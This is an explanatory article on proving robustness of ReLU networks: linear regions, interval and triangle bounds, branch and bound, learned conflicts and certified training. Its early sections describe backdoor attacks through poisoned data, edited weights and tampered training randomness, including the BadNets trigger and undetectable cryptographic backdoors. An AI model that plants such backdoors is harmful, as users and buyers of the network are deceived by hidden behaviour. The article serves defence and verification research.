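# Provable robustness and accuracy guarantees for ReLU neural networks, and whether they extend to backdoor defence

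## ReLU networks, certificates and backdoors

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets by fitting the function to example data. In a ReLU network, the only nonlinear operation is the rectified linear unit, max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Everything else is multiplication by weights and addition, so the function consists of flat pieces joined at their edges. This makes it possible to prove, for example, that no small change to a particular photograph will change the label the network gives it.

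A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone involved in training a network has planted in it. The behaviour appears only when the input contains a trigger, and the network works well on ordinary inputs. A ReLU network with a backdoor is still a ReLU network, and all its weights can be inspected, so one might hope that the same kind of proof could rule backdoors out.

### Layers and linear regions

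A layer takes a list of numbers x and computes Ax + b, where the matrix A holds the weights and the vector b holds constants called biases. It then applies max(0, z) to each entry of the result. Each entry, together with its ReLU, is a neuron. The last layer leaves the ReLU out, so a network with two hidden layers computes

f(x) = A₃ · ReLU(A₂ · ReLU(A₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃.

A classifier has one output per label, and its answer is the label with the highest output.

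A neuron is active on an input if the number reaching its ReLU is positive, and inactive otherwise. If we fix the activation pattern, meaning which neurons are active and which are inactive, each ReLU just multiplies its input by 1 or 0, so the whole network becomes a single matrix times x plus a constant. Such a function is affine, though most people call it linear. The inputs that share an activation pattern form a linear region, whose borders are defined by linear inequalities, one per neuron.

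*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) gives an example network small enough to check by hand. The network has two inputs, x and y, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and no biases. The first layer applies ReLU to x, y and −y, giving p, q and r. The second layer applies ReLU to −p + q − r, to q and to r. The output is the first of these three values minus the second plus the third.

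For the input (1, 2), the first layer gives (1, 2, 0), the second layer also gives (1, 2, 0), and the output is 1 − 2 + 0 = −1. The same neurons are active for every input with x > 0 and y > x, and the output throughout that region is exactly −x. At (2, 1), the first neuron of the second layer receives −2 + 1 = −1 and is inactive, and the output is −y. The formula changes because this neuron switches off when the input crosses the line y = x.

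Six neurons could in principle be on or off in 64 combinations, but only 7 occur in this network. In general, n neurons allow at most 2ⁿ linear regions, a bound that *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) derives for image-processing networks. The bound is usually far from tight, but it helps explain why proofs about large ReLU networks take so much computation, since a naive proof would check the regions one at a time. Stargalla and colleagues found six non-equivalent definitions of "linear region" in the literature, and their small network has between 3 and 7 regions depending on the definition. The count of 7 comes from defining regions by activation pattern, which is the useful definition for checking a network neuron by neuron.

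### Perturbations and local robustness

A perturbation is a change δ that turns an input x into x + δ. Two common measures of its size are the l-infinity distance, which is the largest change to any single coordinate, and the l2 (Euclidean) distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

An image from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 greyscale pixels, which can be scaled to run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Changing every pixel by 0.1 is a perturbation of l-infinity size 0.1 and l2 size 2.8. Turning a single black pixel white has size 1 by both measures. An l-infinity limit of 0.1 therefore allows a faint change across the whole image but rules out a single bright dot, which matters a good deal for backdoors.

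Local robustness is a statement about one input x\* and one radius ε: every input within distance ε of x\* gets the same label as x\*. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, write it as an inequality. If y\* is the label of x\*, then for every x with ‖x − x\*‖ ≤ ε and every label i,

f(x)\_y\* − f(x)\_i ≥ 0.

This means the output for the original label never falls below the output for any other label. An input inside the ball that violates the inequality is an adversarial example.

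A local robustness certificate covers one ball around one input, which is less than most people want. Goodfellow and Papernot (2017), in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, objected that nobody can list all the inputs near which a classifier should be constant. They also thought the balls somewhat arbitrary. Researchers choose balls small enough that human observers agree everything inside shows the same thing, but the full set of images that still show a seven, for example, is surely larger and less regular in shape. Both objections apply to local robustness however good the proofs become.

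### Tested and proved

A quick way to examine robustness is to attack the network by starting at x\*, using the gradient to find changes likely to flip the label, and checking whether it flips. A flip proves that the network is not robust at x\*, but a failed attack is only weak evidence of robustness, because a better attack might have succeeded. Goodfellow and Papernot point out that finding n inputs that cause failure gives a lower bound on how many exist, whereas a security guarantee needs an upper bound. They quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra: "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs." *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) similarly distinguishes auditing, which searches for violations, from verification, which aims to show that there are none.

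A verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute a stated property of a fixed network and returns "true", "false" or "unknown". A sound verifier never returns "true" when the property is false. A complete verifier, given enough time, always proves the property or finds a counterexample.

A program that always answers "unknown" is sound but useless. Completeness alone can be almost as uninformative. Szász and colleagues use a weaker definition, under which a verifier is complete if it answers "true" whenever the property holds. They point out that a plain attack search meets this definition if it answers "true" whenever it finds no attack. People want a sound and complete verifier that finishes in reasonable time, but Vidal and Ferry still see a large gap between the networks that verifiers can fully handle and those that companies deploy.

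A certificate is a proved statement about a network, a prediction or a training procedure, together with the conditions under which it holds. These conditions are easy to overlook. For instance, a proof of local robustness usually applies to the network as a function on real numbers, but the deployed copy computes with rounded numbers.

### A white square in the corner

The standard example of a backdoor again uses digit images. An attacker takes some of the training images, stamps a small white square in the corner of each, changes their labels to 0, and puts them back. The network trained on this mixture learns to classify digits, but it also learns to label images with the white square as 0. The square is called the trigger, and 0 is the target label. Tampering with the training data to change the trained model is called poisoning. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised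 Learning* (2026) still uses this setup, with a 3 × 3 white square in the bottom-right corner, class 0 as the target, and poisoning rates of 5, 10 and 20 per cent.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) introduced the attack in *BadNets*. They started from an ordinary digit classifier with ReLU layers and 99.5% accuracy. The trigger was either one bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels, placed in a corner they had checked was dark in all the clean images. They ran the single-pixel attack for all 90 pairs of source and target digits. On clean images, the error was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of the original network, and in some cases slightly below it. On triggered images, the network failed to output the attacker's label at most 0.09% of the time. A buyer who tests such a network on held-out clean images will measure high accuracy and miss the backdoor, because none of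 those images contains the trigger.

They did the same with street signs. After training a sign detector on poisoned data, they stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. (They took the note off again afterwards.)

The usual measure of such an attack is the attack success rate, the share of inputs that the network assigns the target label once the trigger is added. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) counts only inputs whose true label is something else. This is sensible because roughly one digit in ten is a 0, so when the target label is 0, a network without a backdoor would otherwise score about 10% just by classifying those digits correctly. The success rate means little without the accuracy on clean inputs, because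 an attacker needs both to be high.

Adding the 3 × 3 white square to a black background changes the image by 3 in the l2 norm and by 1 in the l-infinity norm, the largest l-infinity change possible. A robustness certificate for changes of up to 0.1 per pixel therefore does not cover this change.

A trigger need not be a patch. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) defines a backdoor by a secret key and a procedure that uses the key to turn any input into a nearby one that the model labels differently. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a loan classifier. The firm could then sell applicants instructions for altering the last few digits of the requested amount so that the classifier approves the loan. The bank's spot checks on held-out applications would miss this because such inputs hardly ever turn up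 by chance. In this version the triggered input is also an adversarial example for the original application, so backdoor defence overlaps with adversarial robustness.

### Three ways in

The most familiar way to insert a backdoor is to poison the training data. In a clean-label attack, the attacker does this while leaving the poisoned examples correctly labelled. According to NIST (2025), the US standards agency, such attacks typically need more poisoned samples than attacks that change labels, but assume a more realistic attacker.

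Whoever trains the network or supplies it pre-trained can also insert a backdoor by editing the weights directly. In the scenario Gu and colleagues describe, the user checks only the accuracy of the returned network.

The last route is through the random numbers used in training, for example to set the initial weights. Goldwasser and colleagues construct backdoors for certain training methods in which the attacker runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Inspecting the training data could not reveal this tampering. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, lists malicious training code as a separate route, and such code could contain a doctored random number generator.

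How much an inspector can find also depends on access. An inspector with white-box access has the full weights, while one with black-box access can only submit inputs and read the outputs. NIST defines these terms by what an attacker knows, but Goldwasser and colleagues apply them to the defender, whose access is what matters for backdoor detection. Some of their backdoors are undetectable even with white-box access, in a precise sense that rests on cryptographic assumptions.

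### Four tasks for a defender

"Backdoor defence" covers at least four different jobs, and a proof that one of them succeeds may be no help at all with another.

1. Showing that a network has no trigger. Pham and Sun (2022), in *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, state this formally: given a network, a trigger shape and a success rate θ, show that no trigger of that shape achieves a rate of θ or more. In local robustness the image is fixed and the change is small. In this problem one and the same stamp has to work across many images, its pixels can take any value from black to white, and it can sit anywhere (a 3 × 3 stamp fits into a digit image in 26 × 26 = 676 places). Pham and Sun mostly leave out triggers that vary from image to image. Ruling those out as well would include local robustness as a special case, and they expect it to be much harder.

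2. Flagging a triggered input at run time. The defender accepts that the network may have a backdoor and tries only to notice when the input at hand sets it off. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies a formal version in which the attacker's strategy must work for a trigger drawn at random. This restriction takes away the attacker's freedom to pick whichever trigger the defender handles worst.

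3. Removing a backdoor. Once a defender has found one, the usual remedies are to prune neurons or to train the network further on clean data. It may also be possible to skip the finding. Obtaining correct outputs from a suspect network, without first deciding whether it has a backdoor, goes by the name of mitigation. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse one such method, which evaluates the classifier on inputs with random noise added, and they warn that it depends on knowing a limit on how far the trigger can move an input.

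4. Certifying the training procedure. One kind of certificate limits the damage from poisoning, by showing that no change to the training data within a stated budget would have altered a given prediction. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) carries exact verification over from test inputs to training data in this way. Another kind is a proof that the trainer ran the agreed algorithm correctly. Such a proof has to cover the random numbers too, or it misses the backdoors that enter through them.

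What a defender can certify depends largely on what they control. A hospital that downloads a finished network can inspect the weights for as long as it likes, but it cannot certify how somebody else trained it. A company that trains its own network on images scraped from the web controls the weights and the random numbers used in training, but the data may be poisoned. For each of the four tasks, the question is whether a proof is possible, under what assumptions, and with what trade-offs.

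## Proving that one prediction is robust

To prove local robustness at an input x\*, a verifier must show that the margin over each rival label (the output for the label of x\* minus the rival's output) never falls below zero in the ball around x\*. Deciding this exactly is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. Most verifiers therefore start by computing a quick lower bound on each margin. If every bound is zero or more, the prediction is proved robust. If any bound is negative, the prediction may still be robust, because the bound can be lower than the true minimum, and the verifier needs a tighter one.

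A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to show all the steps. Let x₁ and x₂ each range over [−1, 1], which is the l-infinity ball of radius 1 around (0, 0). The hidden neurons receive

z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂.

The output for label B is y = ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂), and the output for label A is always 2.5. At (0, 0), y = 0, so the label is A. The margin is 2.5 − y, and the prediction is robust if y ≤ 2.5 on the whole square. The largest value of y on the square is 2, so the prediction is robust. The verifier has to prove that y ≤ 2.5 there without trying infinitely many inputs.

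### Interval bounds

The method that needs the least computation passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Since x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, both z₁ and z₂ lie between −2 and 2. Each ReLU then outputs a value between 0 and 2, so y is at most 4. The proof fails because this bound is above 2.5.

If the inputs to a layer Wx + b lie in a box with centre c and half-widths r, the range of its outputs is Wc + b ± |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. The ReLU then replaces any negative end of the range with zero. Bounding the whole network this way takes about as much computation as running it twice.

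The bound of 4 is loose because intervals don't capture how the neurons depend on each other. z₁ can reach 2 only when x₂ is 1, and z₂ can reach 2 only when x₂ is −1, so no input makes both reach 2. In a deep network, this looseness builds up from layer to layer.

Intervals are still useful for sorting neurons into stable and unstable ones. If the range of a neuron's input lies entirely on one side of zero, the neuron is stable, meaning it is either active for every input in the ball or inactive for all of them, so its ReLU is linear there. If the range includes both signs, the neuron is unstable. All the difficulty comes from unstable neurons, and both neurons in the example are unstable.

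### The triangle relaxation

A relaxation is a simpler set that contains every value the network can produce, and perhaps others. Any bound that holds for the relaxation also holds for the network.

Suppose the input z of an unstable neuron lies between l < 0 and u > 0. The graph of its ReLU over this range is a flat segment followed by a rising one. The smallest convex shape containing both segments is a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Its upper side has slope u/(u − l), which gives

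ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Verifiers usually bound the ReLU from below with one line through the origin, ReLU(z) ≥ αz, which is valid for any slope α between 0 and 1.

In the example l = −2 and u = 2 for both neurons, so the upper line has slope 1/2 and each ReLU is at most z/2 + 1. Adding the two gives

y ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The upper bound on y improves from 4 to 3 because x₂ cancels out, a cancellation that interval bounds do not capture. The new bound is still not tight enough to prove y ≤ 2.5.

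### Working backwards from the output

CROWN (2018) and DeepPoly (2019) are two standard ways to do this calculation for networks with many layers. In its backward form, the calculation starts with the output written as a linear function of the last hidden layer. To get an upper bound, the verifier replaces each ReLU that has a positive coefficient with its upper line, and each ReLU that has a negative coefficient with its lower line. It then writes that layer's inputs in terms of the layer before, and repeats both steps until the bound depends only on the network's inputs.

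*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) gives the last step as a formula. If the upper bound is Ax + c on a box with centre x̂ and radius ε, its largest value on the box is Ax̂ + |A|ε + c. In the example, A = (1, 0), x̂ = (0, 0), ε = 1 and c = 2, so the largest value is again 3.

The triangle for a neuron depends on the neuron's bounds l and u, so the verifier must bound every hidden neuron before it can bound the output. It can do this layer by layer, treating each neuron as the output and running the same procedure. Loose bounds in an early layer make wide triangles, which loosen the bounds in all later layers.

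The slope α matters only where the calculation uses a lower line. If the output in the example is instead ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂), the upper bound becomes z₁/2 + 1 − αz₂. Its maximum over the square is 2 when α = 0, which is the output's true maximum, and 3 when α = 1. A refinement of CROWN, α-CROWN, adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent to tighten the final bound as far as it can. The adjustment can stop at any time because every intermediate choice of slopes gives a valid bound.

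For the original y, no adjustment of α helps. Its upper bound uses only upper lines, and l and u determine those completely.

### Encoding the network exactly

The alternative is to keep the ReLU as it is and use a general solver. Reluplex, from 2017, did this with an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that decides whether a mixture of logical and arithmetic conditions has a solution. It searches for a counterexample, which here is an input in the square with y ≥ 2.5. If there is none, the property holds.

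Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *PICID*, write such a query as a list of linear equations, a lower and upper limit for every variable, and one ReLU condition per neuron. If f₁ and f₂ stand for the outputs of the two neurons, the equations for the example are

x₁ + x₂ − z₁ = 0, x₁ − x₂ − z₂ = 0 and f₁ + f₂ − y = 0.

The limits are −1 ≤ x₁, x₂ ≤ 1 and y ≥ 2.5, and the ReLU conditions are f₁ = ReLU(z₁) and f₂ = ReLU(z₂). Reluplex first uses the simplex algorithm for linear programs to look for values that satisfy the equations and limits. It might find x₁ = x₂ = 0 with f₁ = f₂ = 1.25, which breaks both ReLU conditions, since ReLU(0) = 0. Reluplex then tries to repair the broken conditions one at a time. If one keeps breaking, it handles the active and inactive cases separately. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, is still one of the main verifiers.

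Mixed-integer programming encodes the choice between active and inactive as a variable s that must be 0 or 1. For an unstable neuron with input z, output f and limits l and u, the conditions are

f ≥ 0, f ≥ z, f ≤ us and f ≤ z − l(1 − s).

Setting s = 1 forces f = z, and setting s = 0 forces f = 0. In the example, a solver that maximises y under these conditions finds the true maximum of 2.

If we let s take any value between 0 and 1, we get the triangle relaxation again. The last two conditions for the first neuron are f₁ ≤ 2s₁ and f₁ ≤ z₁ + 2(1 − s₁), and adding them gives f₁ ≤ z₁/2 + 1. This version is an ordinary linear program, and it again gives a bound of 3.

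Even the linear program is slow to solve for a large network, especially if the verifier has to solve it thousands of times. Zhou and colleagues compared the commercial solver Gurobi, stopped after ten iterations, with their own routine for tightening bounds on a graphics processor. The bounds were about equally accurate, but Gurobi took 2.47 seconds per round and their routine took 0.0028 seconds. This is why most of the fast verifiers rely on bound propagation and use general solvers as little as possible.

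### Branch and bound

Branch and bound combines the speed of relaxations with the completeness of exact methods. The verifier first computes a quick bound. If the bound is not good enough, the verifier picks an unstable neuron and splits the problem into two subproblems, one where the neuron is active and one where it is inactive. In each subproblem that neuron's ReLU is linear, so it needs no triangle relaxation and the bound usually tightens. The verifier repeats this for every unsettled subproblem.

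In the example, splitting the first neuron and then, where necessary, the second leaves three cases.

- If z₁ ≤ 0, the first ReLU outputs 0 and y = ReLU(z₂), which is at most 2. The second neuron is still unstable here, but the bound is good enough without splitting it.
- If z₁ ≥ 0, the first ReLU outputs z₁, and the triangle for the second neuron gives y ≤ z₁ + z₂/2 + 1 = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1, which can reach 3. This is too high, so the second neuron has to be split as well. With z₂ ≥ 0, y = z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁ ≤ 2.
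- With z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≤ 0, y = z₁ = x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2.

Every point of the square falls under at least one of these cases, so y ≤ 2 everywhere and the prediction is robust.

The proof covers one network, one input and one set of changes, namely shifts of up to 1 in each coordinate of (0, 0). Slightly larger shifts can break the property. At (1.3, 0), for example, the output y is 2.6 and the label changes to B. Further training changes the weights, so the same prediction then needs a new proof. When researchers report that a network is robust on some share of a test set, they have run this procedure separately for each image.

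Branch and bound is complete because, once the verifier has split every unstable neuron, each remaining subproblem is a linear program that it can solve exactly. However, n unstable neurons can lead to 2ⁿ subproblems. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes the practical remedy of tightening the bounds again after each split so that many branches end early. In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a tree size of 163 for a digit classifier with 512 ReLUs, a tiny fraction of 2⁵¹².

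A verifier can also split the inputs. The simplest rule, according to *Closing the Loop* (2026), is to halve the input coordinate with the widest range. In the example, cutting x₁ into [−1, 0], [0, 0.5] and [0.5, 1] and drawing new triangles in each part gives upper bounds of 4/3, 1.8 and 2.4, which also proves the property. Input splitting works well for controllers with a few inputs, but it is infeasible for a digit image because halving each of the 784 pixel ranges once would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes.

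Practical verifiers combine these methods in order of increasing computation. α,β-CROWN, which won the field's annual competition in 2025, first runs an attack that looks for a counterexample, then tries bound propagation alone, and only then starts to branch. Its other components include cutting planes and, for smaller networks, mixed-integer programming, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

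### Which neuron to split

A bad split near the top of the tree wastes time, because the verifier then has to do nearly the same work in both halves. The usual rule, BaBSR, scores each unstable neuron with a quick estimate of how much splitting it would improve the bound. Another rule, FSB (filtered smart branching), tries splitting each of the neurons with the best BaBSR scores and keeps the split that gives the best bound.

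Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, choose which neuron to split by looking at the point where the relaxation fails. In the example, the bound x₁ + 2 is highest when x₁ = 1, whatever x₂ is, and their formula gives the point (1, −1). The true output there is 2, so this is a spurious counterexample, meaning that it violates the property in the relaxation but not in the network. At this point z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 2. The upper line for the first neuron is 1 above its ReLU, while the upper line for the second touches its ReLU. The whole error therefore comes from the first neuron, so their method splits that neuron.

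Their score multiplies this gap by the neuron's weight in the bound. They count only errors from upper lines, reasoning that adjusting α already deals with the lower ones. They tested the rule inside α,β-CROWN, mostly on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The table shows the mean number of branches and mean time.

| Network | BaBSR | Counterexample-guided rule | FSB |
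|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699 (9.8 s) | 8 (7.1 s) | 6 (10.3 s) |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533 (25.2 s) | 52,884 (30.9 s) | 19,768 (19.6 s) |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474 (40.7 s) | 48,757 (29.4 s) | 34,936 (26.1 s) |
| MNIST ConvBig | 911 (8.5 s) | 996 (9.6 s) | 651 (8.4 s) |

The drop in mean branches from 1,699 to 8 overstates the improvement. The median with BaBSR was 1, so a few hard problems account for nearly all of its mean, and the time fell by only about a quarter. FSB needed the fewest branches on all four networks and the least time on three of them. Li and colleagues include FSB only as a reference point because it uses more computation per decision, but it looks like the better default for someone who only needs verification results.

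*Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) takes FSB's approach further by simulating two levels of splits for each candidate neuron near the top of the tree. Further down, it returns to a rule that needs less computation. On a benchmark of 235 properties defined by patterns of active neurons, this raised the number Marabou solved from 30 to 47, a 57% increase. On four digit classifiers, with 500 problems each, the change in the number solved ranged from one fewer to nine more. α,β-CROWN became 15 to 24% faster on the problems that needed branching, but it solved only one more problem on each of two benchmarks and no more on the other four. Lookahead also adds a fixed amount of computation, which is wasted on easy problems. One easy problem went from 0.22 seconds to 2.48, while a hard one went from 538 seconds to 66.

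Ren and colleagues keep the usual scores but split several neurons at once. Each split down a path in the tree nearly always improves the bound, though in α,β-CROWN the bound can occasionally get worse because the slopes α also change. Their method uses the rate of improvement to estimate how many splits a path will need, jumps to that depth and corrects the estimate if it was wrong. On five networks, its average time was 17 to 29% lower than α,β-CROWN's. The best case was 44.7% faster and the worst 16.7% slower.

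### Cutting planes and learned conflicts

A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra linear inequality that removes part of the relaxation without removing any values the network can actually produce. In the example, the cut f₁ + f₂ ≤ 2 would prove the property immediately. Such inequalities are hard to find without already knowing the answer.

Mixed-integer solvers routinely generate cuts, and an earlier extension of CROWN used them. This does not work for the largest networks in the benchmarks, with 14 to 32 million parameters, because the solver can run out of time before it produces any cuts. BICCOS, the method presented in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2025), takes its cuts from the search tree instead. Suppose the verifier has shown that no counterexample has neurons 1 and 3 both inactive. The 0-or-1 variables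 of every counterexample must then satisfy s₁ + s₃ ≥ 1, and the verifier can add this inequality to all the other subproblems.

The unchanged inequality doesn't help in the same tree, because the other branches already satisfy it by making neuron 1 or neuron 3 active. BICCOS therefore tries dropping neurons from the list and checks whether the proof still holds. If neuron 3 alone is enough, the cut becomes s₃ ≥ 1, which fixes neuron 3 as active throughout the tree. BICCOS also grows several small trees with different splits before the main search, because a cut from one tree can add new information to another.

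On 200 problems from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photographs, BICCOS raised the number of proved properties from 119 to 125. On TinyImageNet, a set of somewhat larger photographs, the number rose from 135 to 140. The biggest gain was on a smaller CIFAR-10 network, where the share of images proved robust rose from 47.5% to 54.5%, out of a possible 65%.

Isac and colleagues get similar information from the proof that closes a branch. Suppose the verifier has made neuron 2 active and neuron 1 inactive. Then f₁ = 0, f₂ is at most 2 and y is at least 2.5, so f₁ + f₂ − y is at most −0.5. But one of the equations requires this sum to equal 0, so the branch contains no counterexample. Farkas' lemma, a result from linear programming, guarantees that whenever the linear conditions have no solution, some weighted sum of the equations gives a contradiction like this one. Another program can check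 the contradiction with simple arithmetic.

The contradiction depends on neuron 1 being inactive but not on the state of neuron 2, because f₂ ≤ 2 holds either way. The verifier can therefore record a shorter conflict, "neuron 1 is not inactive", and skip every other branch that violates it. Programs for solving logic puzzles have used this technique for decades.

BICCOS and PICID learn facts from a branch only after it closes. Davis and Wu (2026), in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, look for such facts before the search starts, by fixing each unstable neuron in each of its two states, active and inactive, and computing quick bounds. In the example, this is enough for a complete proof. If either neuron 1 or neuron 2 is inactive, y is at most 2, so any counterexample must have both neurons active. But then y = 2x₁, which is also at most 2.

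In larger networks, fixing one neuron as active or inactive often determines the state of others. Davis and Wu collect these implications in a graph and use it to close branches and shorten conflicts. Adding the method to a version of Marabou that already had PICID's conflicts raised the number of properties proved from 99 to 124 on networks for aircraft collision avoidance and from 102 to 137 on digit classifiers. On a benchmark of text classifiers, it proved 24 more properties but found 21 fewer counterexamples, apparently because the search reached them later. The gains were small in α,β-CROWN, which already had BICCOS. It proved one or two more properties on each of three CIFAR-10 networks, and 135 instead of 131 on TinyImageNet.

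Clip-and-Verify, the method of Zhou and colleagues, uses failed bounds to shrink the region that still needs checking. The bound y ≤ x₁ + 2 proved the property only on the part of the square where x₁ ≤ 0.5, so the strip with x₁ between 0.5 and 1 remains. On that strip, z₁ and z₂ lie between −0.5 and 2, so the new upper lines have slope 0.8, and y ≤ 1.6x₁ + 0.8 ≤ 2.4. This proves the property without splitting anything.

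On one benchmark from control engineering, Clip-and-Verify reduced the number of subproblems by 96%, from 142 million to 5.3 million. The time fell only from 115 seconds to 84, because each subproblem took more work, and the verifier still proved the same 40 properties. On another benchmark, the number of subproblems halved but the time nearly doubled. The number of subproblems is therefore a poor measure of progress, though many papers emphasize it. The number of problems solved within a time limit is a better measure, and Clip-and-Verify did increase it on other benchmarks. Together with BICCOS, it proved 131 properties on CIFAR-100 and 144 on TinyImageNet, compared with 121 and 138 for BICCOS alone in the same tests. By the paper's count, at most 168 properties on CIFAR-100 and 157 on TinyImageNet could be provable, which leaves 37 and 13 undecided.

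Finding the largest safe radius for an input takes a series of queries. In the example, where the answer is 1.25, a verifier might try 1, then 1.5, then something in between. Most verifiers start from scratch each time. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) instead reuses conflicts, which are combinations of active and inactive neurons that earlier queries showed no counterexample can have. A conflict found for one ball also holds for any smaller ball around the same input, but not necessarily for a larger one, which contains inputs the earlier proof did not cover. Reusing conflicts made Marabou up to 1.9 times as fast on series of related queries.

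## Certified accuracy: training methods and measured results

Researchers summarise proofs about single images as certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and a verifier proves robust at a stated radius. They also report clean accuracy, measured without perturbation, and accuracy under attack, the share of inputs that the network still classifies correctly under the best available attacks.

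An attack can miss an adversarial example, and a verifier can run out of time, so the true share of robust inputs lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack. *LiST* (2026) states this inequality for Lipschitz networks. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports a CIFAR-10 classifier with 79.2% clean accuracy, 68.4% accuracy under attack and 65.1% certified accuracy, which leaves 3.3% of the test images undecided. The l-infinity limit was 2/255, or two steps on the usual colour scale from 0 to 255.

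They also trained a network purely against attacks. Its accuracy was 88.7% on clean images and 72.4% under attack, but α,β-CROWN could not certify any of the first ten test images within 1,000 seconds each. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, checked 500 images on a similar network and certified 1.2% of them. Although nobody can prove it, such a network may well be more robust than the one with 65.1% certified accuracy.

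Certified accuracy is measured on test images whose correct labels are known, so it doesn't guarantee a correct answer on a new image. For a new image, a verifier can prove only that the network's answer is stable, and Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that an answer can be certified even when the network is confidently wrong.

A certified accuracy figure is also hard to interpret without its norm and radius. The Lipschitz network BRONet, from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), has 81.6% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its certified accuracy is 70.6% at an l2 radius of 36/255, 57.2% at 72/255 and 42.5% at 108/255. Under l-infinity attacks of size 8/255, its accuracy falls to 21.0%. Changing all 3,072 colour values (32 × 32 × 3) in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an l2 distance of 1.74, about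 twelve times the smallest of those certified radii.

All these balls are far too small to contain the white-square trigger. Adding the trigger to a black part of a colour photograph is an l2 change of 5.2, whereas the radius 36/255 is about 0.14.

### Training against bounds

Verifiers fail to certify most predictions of networks that were not trained for verification. Certified training computes bounds during training and adjusts the weights to improve those bounds.

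Training lowers a loss, a number that is high when the network does badly. With two labels, the usual loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the margin of the correct label. In the two-neuron example above, the margin at (0, 0) is 2.5, so the loss is 0.08. The smallest margin on the square is 0.5, so the true worst-case loss is 0.47. The interval upper bound on y is 4, which gives a margin of −1.5 and a loss of 1.70.

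Adversarial training lowers the loss at the worst input an attack can find. This loss never exceeds the true worst-case loss, and it can be far lower if the attack is weak. Training with interval bound propagation (IBP) instead lowers an upper bound on the worst-case loss, computed by passing intervals through the network. Lowering this bound requires wider margins or narrower intervals, so by the end of training even plain intervals can certify many predictions. Training at the full perturbation radius from the start is unstable, so the radius usually starts at zero and grows over many passes through the data.

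Training with tighter bounds usually produces worse networks, even though those bounds are more accurate. De Palma attributes this to the smoothness and continuity of the loosest bounds. An interval bound changes only slightly when the weights change slightly, whereas a tighter bound can jump. One common rule for computing tighter bounds, for example, sets the lower slope of each unstable neuron to 0 or 1, whichever gives the smaller relaxation, so a tiny change in a weight can switch the slope. Gradient descent works poorly with such jumps. Melis and colleagues add that IBP training produces networks on which interval bounds are fairly tight, so much of the looseness disappears during training.

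This tendency has exceptions. CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the hidden layers and the tighter CROWN bounds for the output. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) carefully tuned CROWN-IBP and plain IBP on CIFAR-10. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, CROWN-IBP reached 60.9% certified accuracy, against 56.0% for plain IBP, and its clean accuracy was 7 points higher. At 8/255, plain IBP had slightly higher certified accuracy, 35.4% against 34.4%.

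IBP training lowers clean accuracy. In the earlier benchmark *CTBENCH* (2024), a network trained with plain IBP for perturbations of up to 2/255 classified 67.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. The adversarially trained network of Melis and colleagues classified 88.7% correctly. *CTBENCH* also found that certified networks have fewer active neurons.

### Mixing attacks with intervals

Most of the better recent methods combine the loss under attack with the interval loss. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the two. With a weight of 0.1 on the interval loss, the loss in the small example would be 0.9 × 0.47 + 0.1 × 1.70 ≈ 0.60. SABR finds an adversarial example and propagates a small box around it through the network, because a smaller box gives tighter intervals.

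Neither loss is an upper bound on the worst case any more, but the certificate is still valid because it comes from a verifier that checks the trained network. Training only has to produce a network that branch and bound can verify.

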